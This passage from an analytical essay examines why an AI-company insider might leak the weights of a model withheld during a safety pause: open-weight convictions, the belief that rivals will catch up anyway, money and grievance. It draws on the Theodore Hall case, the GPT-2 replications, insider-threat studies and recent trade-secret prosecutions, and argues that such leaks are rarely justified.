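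A company's motives for withholding a model do not determine whether the model is dangerous. The company might withhold a dangerous model only to protect its sales, or sincerely fear a harmless one. The danger depends on what the model can do, and an insider knows more about that than the public does, but not necessarily enough. Someone who works on a model's mathematical ability may never have seen the results of its biology tests, and could be sure that the danger is exaggerated because they have not worked on it.

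#### Limits that supporters accept

The letter's signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they did not name an ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish. They asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard makes sense for ordinary misuse, where regulators can learn from small incidents, but less sense for a pandemic, where it is too late to prevent the harm once it has been demonstrated.

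They also did not ask companies to publish everything. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their strongest models closed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who promoted the letter, wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". The Cato Institute's article strongly defends open models but says that "open or closed is not inherently better or worse". These people want open-weight models to exist and governments to leave them alone, which is consistent with a company keeping a particular model private.

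The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, states a clearer limit. It wants Congress to let AI companies cooperate on security without fear of antitrust cases. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once they "pass independent risk evaluations". The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and "safe enough to publish", and the institute admits that the range of models that qualify may be narrow. A company that withholds a model because it did badly on such tests would be following the institute's rule.

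Amodei would allow open weights for models without dangerous capabilities, so he and the institute agree more than their tone suggests. They differ mainly over how eagerly companies should release those models.

Some supporters of openness also want a pause. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants to stop frontier AI development. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues for leaving open models alone because they are too weak to start improving themselves and smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for this. If someone leaked a frontier model, the first reason might no longer apply, though the second still could.

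OpenAI's behaviour in July also suggests that wanting more open models does not make people oppose a pause. While the company was backing the open-weights letter, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI development.

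An insider could still believe that developers should publish every model, however dangerous. The argument would then apply to any withheld model without further proof. But the insider would have to answer Amodei's biology example, and the Manhattan Institute, the Cato Institute and the letter's signatories do not defend a position this extreme.

### From belief to breach of confidence

Even if the insider is right that the company ought to publish the model, it does not follow that the insider may publish it. A civil servant can think that the government should open its archives without being entitled to hand out the files. People who campaign for open weights are arguing about what companies should do and what the law should allow. Whether an employee may publish the weights when the company refuses is a question about the employee's promises, and it needs its own argument.

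The July letter offers no argument for leaking withheld weights. Its signatories defended distillation as a normal technique, but they said that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns" and called for legal and commercial measures against such efforts. They were thinking mainly of outsiders who query a closed model in order to copy it. An insider who published the weights would take far more, so the signatories would probably object at least as much. The open-source programmers they admire, unlike a leaker, mostly had the right to give away the code they released.

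A duty of confidence is not absolute, and most people would forgive an employee who broke one to prevent a disaster. A leak of weights would qualify only if keeping the model closed would cause serious harm, publishing it would prevent that harm, and there was no acceptable way to prevent it within the rules. Publishing a harmless model withheld for profit is the easiest to defend, but its release would make little difference. The release of a dangerous model matters more, but could itself cause a disaster.

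The case for leaking the weights might be stronger if a company kept a very powerful model and its benefits to itself, because the fear of concentrated power would then have a real basis. Even so, an insider could tell a regulator or the public about the model without leaking its weights.

Employees who want more open models can argue inside the company, sign public letters, or take a job with one of the many firms that publish weights, all without leaking anything. The company may still refuse to release its models. But someone who leaks a model because too few people control AI is also making a decision alone for everybody else.

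### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall is the closest historical example of an insider who gave away a dangerous technology out of conviction. He graduated from Harvard at eighteen and joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, as a physicist. In late 1944, at nineteen, he contacted a Soviet agent, Sergei Kurnakov, and over the following months he gave the Soviet Union secrets from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. American codebreakers had identified him by 1950, but the authorities never charged him, partly because a trial could have shown Moscow that they were reading its messages.

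In 1997, when he was 71, Hall explained himself in a written statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. He had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. He said he had planned only a brief meeting to tell the Soviets that the project existed, but "it was not to be". He did not admit to any particular act of spying there, though he was more direct in a television interview the next year.

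Hall gave a fuller account in a memorandum reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*. As a young man he had seen wartime politics as a contest between "the good guys and the bad guys" and feared that the bad guys might one day take over the United States. He thought this "probably wouldn't happen anyhow", but believed he could make it less likely at little risk to himself. Looking back, he called his younger self "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself" and admitted that he had been wrong about the Soviet state. But he still thought the "brash youth had the right end of the stick" and was not ashamed of him.

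Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is suspicious of Hall's explanation because an old man could more easily talk about the balance of power in 1997 than a teenager could in 1944. He suspects that ego played a part. Kurnakov's report from November 1944 supports some of Hall's account. According to the report, Hall said he did not want the Soviet Union to be "a blackmailed power" at a peace conference. But he also said that no other country "could be entrusted with such a terrible thing", which goes beyond wanting to end a monopoly. Kurnakov may have exaggerated his new source's loyalty, but Hall later admitted that his faith in the Soviet system had been mistaken.

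Hall was wrong about the Soviet state, and by the time he realised it, he could not take back what he had disclosed. Anyone whose case for disclosure depends on trusting the recipients runs the same risk. Someone who leaks weights to the public does not have to trust a particular government, but they do have to accept that any government, company or criminal can download them.

Other scientists on the project shared Hall's fear of a nuclear-armed world but did not become spies. Gusterson (2023) contrasts Hall's faith in deterrence, the idea that armed rivals will be too afraid to attack each other, with the efforts of Robert Oppenheimer, Isidor Rabi and Leo Szilard to steer the world away from it. Those efforts failed. The arms race went ahead, and the Soviet Union vetoed an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Hall's widow, Joan, believed that his actions probably helped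 prevent a violent crisis for decades. Nobody can test that claim, and even if she was right, Hall could not have known it at nineteen.

The comparison with a model leak fails in at least two ways. Hall was trying to break a monopoly held by one government, whereas in 2026 several companies in the United States and China are competing to build the best models. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were little more than four months behind the leading closed American ones. Hall also was not defying a pause, because the United States was not withholding the bomb on safety grounds and went on to use two.

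He also gave away knowledge, whereas a leaked model is a finished product. Wellerstein notes that the Soviets repeated the American work themselves, and that most of the labour in building a bomb goes into making the nuclear material. It is hard to say how much time the spies saved them. Anyone with enough computers could start using a leaked model almost at once.

Finally, Hall passed his secrets to one government, not to the public, which makes his act closer to theft than to a leak. His hope that two nuclear powers would restrain each other depended on both having cities to lose. That kind of deterrence does not work against an anonymous person who has a leaked model and an engineered virus, because a government may never learn whom to threaten.

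## The belief that rivals will get there anyway

An insider can want to end a pause without caring whether model weights are public. They may think the pause is pointless because other companies will soon have a model just as good. People outside the laboratories also make versions of this *futility argument*. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that open-weight models now took four months to catch up instead of ten, and that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

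Neither man was talking about leaks. To justify one, an insider would have to take the argument further:

1. Rivals will build a model as capable as the withheld one, whatever the pausing developer does.
2. At least one of them will soon publish its weights.
3. The pause therefore only delays public access for a short time, which achieves nothing.
4. Publishing the withheld weights now therefore does no harm.

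### A pointless pause and a harmless leak

A pause can be pointless even though a leak would do harm. If a rival starts selling an equally capable model as a service a week after the pause begins, the pause no longer keeps that ability from paying customers, so the developer might as well sell its own model. But the rival would still control who uses its service, while nobody can control who uses leaked weights.

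A pause can be useful even when rivals catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic used their 2026 pauses for safety and security work, and a rival's progress doesn't make an unsafe training run at OpenAI any safer. Such a pause has a purpose beyond keeping an ability out of the world.

A leak would change little if equivalent weights were already public. But if they are still some months away, the leak gives everyone the model that much earlier, and whether it does harm depends on how much those months matter.

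### The cost of arriving early

Let *L* be the number of months until a model equivalent to the withheld one becomes public anyway, and let *h* be the net harm that public availability does each month, after subtracting the good. The harm a leak adds is then roughly

h × L

Harm after month L would have happened without the leak, so the leak does not cause it. Suppose public access to the model leads to one serious cyberattack a month. The leak then adds four attacks if L is 4 and twelve if L is 12. It is harmless only if the monthly harm h or L is zero, and the futility argument shows at most that L is small.

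Some harms are better described as a chance of disaster. If each month of availability carried a 1% risk of an engineered pandemic (an invented figure), the public would face a risk of about 4% if the rival's release came four months later, or about 11% if it came twelve months later. "Only a few months" may therefore not be reassuring.

By the same argument, a leak would also do proportionally less good. Suppose the model's availability does 5 units of harm and 3 units of good each month. If L is 12, the leak adds 60 units of harm and 36 of good, a net harm of 24. If L is 4, it adds 20 and 12, a net harm of 8. A shorter wait reduces the leak's effect but cannot make a harmful leak beneficial.

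Insiders who think availability does more good than harm face the same problem. If the public will have an equivalent model in four months, a leak adds only four months of benefit. But prosecution or the loss of a career is as bad for the leaker when L is 4 as when it is 12, so an insider who believes that rivals are about to publish has a good reason to wait for them.

Treating h as constant is a simplification, because defenders can use the time before a release to prepare. Suppose software companies need six months to fix the flaws that a model can find, and the model does 10 units of harm a month until then and 2 afterwards. If L is 4, a leak adds 40 units, as the simple formula predicts. If L is 12, it adds 72 units (six months at 10 and six at 2) instead of 120. This assumes the companies work at the same speed either way. A defence against an engineered virus might take years, in which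 case the harm would stay at the higher rate and the full 120 would apply.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best evidence about L is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day of the period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

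That test is lenient because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if uncertainty in the scores could plausibly put it ahead. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so these figures don't support the prediction that the gap is about to disappear.

Hacking ability is more relevant to a model withheld as dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with short tasks that each require a particular skill, and with simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. It matched one from almost seven months earlier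 on the networks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these tests. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders who have the best closed models to prepare. It also warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later joint British and American test found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far behind the leading American models. In October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months.

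Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, arrived at a shorter estimate. For each open-weight release, he looked up how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score on a fixed index. Most of the gaps were between two and six months, and the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (December 2026).

But public test scores may overstate the ability of open-weight models, because developers can tune them to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that correction applies to Epoch's estimate of four months, the real lag is closer to eight. The analysis also notes that the gap could be overstated, because testers often run open-weight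 models through outside providers that may degrade them.

These estimates also assume that the user has the hardware to run the model. Mozilla, which supports open models and puts the lag at little more than four months, said in September that Kimi K3 is open but that most people who have it can't run it. The model's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A leaked frontier model would probably be as hard to run.

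### Why a withheld model may be further ahead

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public or outside testers can use. A withheld model may be better than any of those closed models. Epoch says its method may understate the gap, partly because leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models. If a company's withheld model is five months ahead of the best model on sale, and open-weight models are four months behind that model, L is about nine months.

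Staff are better placed than outsiders to know how far ahead their own model is, but they have no special knowledge of when a rival in Beijing will catch up. Even experts with the same public data disagree by several months. Insiders will disagree too, and the one who expects the rival to catch up soonest is the most likely to leak the weights. This is one form of the *unilateralist's curse*.

A pause may itself lengthen L. Chinese developers may owe part of their progress to distilling American models, and in July the White House stepped up its accusations that they do this improperly. If they rely on distillation, they cannot imitate a model that the public has never been able to use. The first premise of the futility argument, that rivals will get there whatever the pausing developer does, would then be partly false.

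The second premise, that a rival will publish its weights, is also less certain than it was. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, took 96 days for Llama 3.1, and has since moved to closed models with Muse Spark. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first planned to give GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Its weights later became public, so that delay was short. But if rivals also decide that their best models are too dangerous to publish, L could be years.

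### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have long argued about this excuse. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 symposium with M. J. Scott-Taggart, Jonathan Glover gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, reasoning that somebody else would otherwise take it. Glover judged acts largely by their results, so he took the excuse seriously.

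The scientist has a better excuse than a leaker would. Only one person can fill the job, so taking it keeps someone else out, and the work starts at about the same time either way. A leak makes the danger start sooner and doesn't stop a rival from publishing its own model later, which would give criminals two models to choose from.

Glover also considered harms too small for anyone to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's meal, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argued that a tiny share of a harm still counts. Similarly, an insider who leaks a model a few months early may add only a tiny risk for any one person, but millions of people would bear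 it.

In a related reply, Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. If insiders at two companies leaked equally dangerous models on the same day, each could truthfully say that the public would have had such a model anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, even though together they had made dangerous models available to anyone who wanted one.

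Another argument is that people should not take part in a wrong even when they can't prevent it. Glover discussed a version by the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. Critics reply that such a person cares more about their own innocence than about what happens to others. That criticism has some force when refusing achieves nothing, but it is weaker against someone who has promised to protect something, because a rival's release of a similar model would not break that person's promise.

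### What the simple model leaves out

The formula h × L counts only the harm from the public getting one model earlier, but a leak can also speed up rivals. A competitor with the weights could study how the model works, train it further, or use it to help with research, without paying for the original training. Suppose h is 10 and L is 4, so the direct harm is 40. If the leak also helps a rival publish a more dangerous successor two months earlier, and that model does 20 units of harm a month, the total doubles to 80. The effect would be smaller if the leading rivals were already close behind, and an insider could argue that this is when they would leak, but smaller companies further back would still gain.

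A leak could also make other developers less willing to pause. A company that pauses gives up sales and time to keep a risky model under control. After a leak, its competitors would see that it had given up both and lost control of the model anyway. Governments considering an agreement to slow development would have a recent example of a pause that failed. But a leak might instead persuade companies to improve security and continue pausing. No insider is publicly known to have broken a pause this way, so nobody can say how large either effect would be.

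The belief that pauses are futile can make them futile, because no developer will stop if each expects the others to carry on. In the same way, an insider who publishes a model because "it will be public anyway" causes the outcome they predicted.

### GPT-2, 2019

Outsiders tested the futility argument in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse them. OpenAI published the smallest of the four versions in February, another in May and a third in August. The largest, which it still withheld, had 1.5 billion weights. It was modest by today's standards but unusually good at writing text for its time.

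Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own version of GPT-2 from OpenAI's published description. He used computing power Google provided free for research, and estimated that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

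Leahy then decided against it, explaining in his *Addendum* that he had "got cold feet" and had not taken the time to evaluate the model properly. With OpenAI's help he found that it was much weaker than the original. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better, his copy scored 43.79 and OpenAI's 18.67. But he still thought that releasing it might do some harm, because somebody could use it as a "shortcut" to a stronger model and save much of the cost of training. The simple formula leaves out this speeding-up effect.

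Leahy's main reason for not publishing his copy of GPT-2, beyond its weakness, was that doing so would undermine norms of caution. In a longer post, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he argued that developers needed to establish those norms before somebody built a truly dangerous model. He worried more about the next decision to withhold a model than about GPT-2. According to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*, he later co-founded EleutherAI, which published open-weight models, and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI.

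Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came to the opposite conclusion. With two colleagues, they trained a copy in August 2019 and published it. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they estimated that the training would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, reports that the copy performed about as well as the original on most of the texts they tested.

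They defended the release by arguing that OpenAI's delay was futile. The delay only worked if replication was hard, and if two beginners could replicate the model, so could many other people. They also expected the release to be useful, because large language models were then the best tools for detecting text written by other models. Their dataset, which they also released, was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

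The students were right that outsiders could build the model, and they proved it by building one. They were not leakers, since they had no duty of confidentiality to OpenAI and published their own work. OpenAI released the original in November, so the students made a model of that size public roughly three months early (L = 3). The harm they added was probably small, because three months is a short time and the model could do only limited damage.

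An insider in 2026 could not safely reason the same way. Copying GPT-2 cost about as much as a new car, but no group of students could afford to train a copy of Astra or Mythos. Only a few companies could, and they may also hold back their results. The abilities that now lead developers to withhold models are also more dangerous than writing plausible text.

By its own account, OpenAI still saw a purpose in its caution after the Brown release. When it published the largest GPT-2 in November, it acknowledged that larger language models had appeared since August. It had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release, which it hoped would be useful when they had more powerful models to publish.

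## Money, careers and grievance

An insider may also want a pause to end because it costs them money or holds back their career, even if they have no view about open weights or how fast rivals are moving. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic have fortunes tied to their employer's success, and a pause can put some of that money at risk. But leaking a model's weights is rarely a good way to get it back.

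### What a pause can cost staff

AI companies pay employees partly in shares, which usually *vest*, or become the employee's own, in stages over several years. Employees of private companies get few chances to sell their shares. An initial public offering (IPO), in which a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, makes selling much easier, so staff lose out if the company postpones it.

In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI was delaying its IPO amid concerns about AI safety, according to Berkowitz and Phifer's *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (2026). Anthropic also pushed its listing back, to November at the earliest. In Taube's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*, Reena Aggarwal, who directs a centre for financial markets at Georgetown University, pointed to volatile markets and high interest rates as other likely causes of such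 delays.

A delayed listing can reduce what staff get for their shares, as well as making them wait. On 18 November, eight of the year's ten largest American listings closed below their initial offering price, a Saxo Bank strategist noted in Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. An OpenAI employee who saw that figure could reasonably worry that the company had missed the best time to sell.

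Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

Anthropic employees could not sell most of their shares at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must commit in writing to the number of shares, price and date of a sale, and many must wait 60 days after committing before they can sell. An employee with $10 million in shares could sell $1 million on the first day and $3.5 million after the results, leaving $5.5 million for sales planned well in advance.

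Anthropic announced its delay to pretraining eleven days after trading began, when staff could have sold only about a tenth of their shares. If the delay lowered the share price, nearly all their shares would lose value. The seven co-founders were even more exposed, because they cannot sell most of their stock for a year. Employees who resented the delay could not easily claim that the people who ordered it had no money at risk.

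Other losses are harder to measure. If a company ties bonuses and promotions to launches, the people who built a cancelled model could miss out through no fault of their own. Little is publicly known about how OpenAI and Anthropic set bonuses, so outsiders can't tell how much the team behind GPT-6.1 Astra lost when OpenAI scrapped it.

Researchers also care about credit. Many came from universities, where careers depend on published work, and both companies have tried to keep some of that open culture to attract staff, The Indian Express reported. If a company withholds a model, its researchers may be unable to publish the methods behind it or tell a future employer what they achieved. The reassignment of more than 100 Anthropic employees in November could feel like a demotion to someone who joined to build the most powerful models.

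Rivals that haven't paused can offer to let insiders who oppose a pause continue their work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that competition was so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, a researcher whose work is paused should have little trouble finding a company that wants to move fast. Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether people would leave once they could sell their shares. It was too early to tell in December, because most of those shares were still locked up.

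The pauses of 2026 were short, and these losses were probably small for most people. A longer pause would increase them. Someone who can tolerate a six-week delay might not tolerate two years of unpublished work while friends at another company become famous for the same discovery.

### What each pressure makes attractive

Posting weights online earns the leaker nothing, and it may reduce the value of their shares. Take an employee with $10 million in shares who planned to sell $4 million at a listing. If a pause delays the listing by six months, the price stays the same, and money earns 5% a year, the delay costs:

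$4 million × 5% × ½ year = $100,000

If the employee leaked the withheld model and the share price fell by 10% because customers no longer needed to pay the company for it, the employee would lose $1 million, ten times what the pause cost. The employee would break even only if the leak restored the original listing date and lowered the price by no more than 1%. The leak would probably delay the listing further while investigators tried to find out who was responsible.

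These figures are invented, and the pause could cost the employee much more. If a market collapse during those six months cut the value of the shares by 30%, the employee would lose $3 million and might be furious. But a leak would not recover any of that money. The only obvious way to profit from a leak is to bet on the share price falling, which is possible once a company is listed but would also expose the leaker to insider trading charges.

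Someone who wants to sell a model has to keep it scarce, because nobody will pay for a file that is free to download. An insider under financial pressure is therefore more likely to steal the model for a rival or a state than to leak it.

A pause is much more likely to make ambitious staff leave than steal model weights, because most people would find it easier to change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar staff from working for a competitor. A well-funded rival will pay for a researcher's skills and general experience, which they can bring without taking any files.

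Recognition is a slightly more plausible motive for a leak. Someone whose best work is in a model that the company has shelved might want the world to see it. But they could get credit for the leak only by identifying themselves, which could lead to prison. They could instead seek recognition by describing the work to a journalist or a new employer, which would breach the same duty of confidence but pose less risk to the public.

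Shares also give employees a reason to protect a model. When a company dismisses someone, it usually cancels their unvested shares, so staff have a lot to lose from any serious breach. But contractors, approved researchers and early customers ordinarily own no shares in the developer, and the two known leaks of weights, LLaMA and Miqu, came from people outside the companies that had built the models. The incentive also weakens with time, because employees who have sold their shares no longer lose money if the company does badly and can better afford to act on principle.

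#### Grievance

A person who wants to hurt their employer may find a leak attractive because it is damaging and can't be undone. The loss to the company deters an employee with shares, but this person wants it. An aggrieved employee could also sue, resign, complain to the press or take secrets to a competitor.

A pause can create grievances even when it is sensible. Managers might announce it without consulting the people who did the work, or protect their own projects while stopping everyone else's. Experiments have found that people steal more after treatment they consider unfair, but none involved model weights.

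The grievances reported at OpenAI are mostly about too little caution. Five people told Reuters that employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, The Indian Express reported. Some left meetings with top managers and the board believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Those who spoke to reporters revealed embarrassing weaknesses, but nobody has suggested that they gave away a model. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one of the people said it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

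### What studies of caught insiders found

Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written for the US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), covers 173 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. She grouped them by when they began spying and looked at their motives, which include money, divided loyalty and *disgruntlement*, meaning resentment of an employer or job.

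Money was an especially important motive for spies who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalty was more common among those who began after 1990, often because they had family or other ties to another country. About 80% of this later group received no payment, and two thirds volunteered without a foreign agent approaching them first.

Those figures weaken the idea that paying staff well makes them safe. If most recent spies were unpaid, an employer cannot prevent espionage just by paying people more than a foreign government would. The figures also show that the lack of a reward would not deter everyone from leaking a model. But a spy with divided loyalty wants to help a particular country, whereas publishing weights also helps that country's enemies.

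Commercial thieves are probably a closer match for AI engineers. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2011) analysed 48 cases for CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University, and described two patterns. An "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or their own business. An "ambitious leader" recruits colleagues to help, usually for a larger plan such as starting a competing company.

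Entitled independents tend to feel that they own what they helped to build, even if they have signed an agreement that it belongs to the employer. Some had become unhappy after the company refused them something, such as a raise or promotion. CERT's researchers found that many thieves took material within about a month of leaving, and that few sold it. They mostly wanted an advantage in their next job.

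This sense of ownership could grow during a pause. An engineer who spent a year training a model might think, "If the company won't use it, I will." That engineer would more likely keep a copy for later work than leak it, since people usually want to benefit from what they regard as theirs. A leak is still possible, because some programmers show ownership by giving their work away. But hundreds of people contribute to a modern model, and no single engineer has a good claim to be its author.

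CERT's evidence on sabotage is more relevant to people who want revenge. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged an employer's computer systems. Most wanted revenge, typically after a dismissal, a dispute or an unwelcome transfer. A vengeful leak would be more like these cases than the 48 thefts, because the leaker would want to cause a loss and would gain nothing. Many of the saboteurs had already left the company when they acted, so a developer that dismisses people during a pause should end their access immediately.

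None of these studies can be used to estimate how likely a resentful employee is to commit a crime, because the researchers looked back at the lives of known offenders and had no comparison group of employees who felt just as cheated and did nothing. Most people who are denied a promotion probably complain to their friends or find another job.

### AI cases and their penalties

#### Linwei Ding and Google

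The most complete legal record concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. From May 2022 he copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. Some months later a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. In a document he circulated, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

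Ding fits the pattern of the entitled independent in several ways. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he acted largely alone, wanted the material for his own business, and moved it to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. When the Department of Justice announced his arrest, the local US attorney said that he had been working "to enrich himself" and two Chinese companies. It is less clear whether he felt entitled to the files. The judge, Vince Chhabria, called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and thought Ding knew very well what he was doing.

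A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay Google about $189,000.

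That sentence was a compromise between the nearly six years prosecutors had asked for and the home confinement Ding had requested (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient. The government is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

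#### Xuechen Li and xAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers. It accused him of taking trade secrets shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. If the accusation is true, Li protected his own wealth by selling his shares before he took the secrets.

The next month xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had brought confidential material, including code for its chatbot Grok, to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for good in June 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that he revealed xAI's secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Her ruling did not decide xAI's separate case against Li.

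#### OpenAI and Apple

OpenAI made a similar complaint to a court in San Jose in October 2026. It said a former employee had sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. It also said the person had presented OpenAI's plans to Apple's senior managers. The employee had worked at OpenAI for six months and sent some of the files on the last day, according to *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026).

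Apple denies this and says it found no OpenAI files on its servers. OpenAI had not filed a claim against Apple at that point and asked only for time to investigate. Apple had sued OpenAI in July, alleging that former Apple staff had taken hardware secrets, which OpenAI disputes. Nobody has proved either set of accusations, and the case will probably go to trial in October 2027. Both disputes concern device plans, not model weights, but they show that the suspected destination for stolen secrets is often the next employer.

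#### The recording device at OpenAI

In October, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and OpenAI engineer, over a hidden recording device. The charge, intercepting conversations, carries up to five years in prison (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, 2026).

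Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million grant of shares when he joined OpenAI in July 2025. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' claim that a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but would not leave until his shares vested. If so, the shares kept him at OpenAI without making him loyal to it. An employer can't tell from the outside whether someone is staying because they believe in the company or are waiting for a payment.

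The case against Alfozan is weaker than the first reports suggested. In November prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that he was a spy, a trade-secret thief or a foreign government's agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A prosecutor then told a hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

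#### What the penalties would mean to a leaker

Of these four cases, only Ding's has produced a criminal conviction. His sentence could lead a potential leaker of weights to underestimate the risk, since prosecutors wanted a much harsher one, the government is still appealing, and courts would probably take the public release of a dangerous model more seriously than the theft of files about chips. For many employees, losing unvested shares would cost far more than Ding's payment to Google.

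### Who is missing from the record

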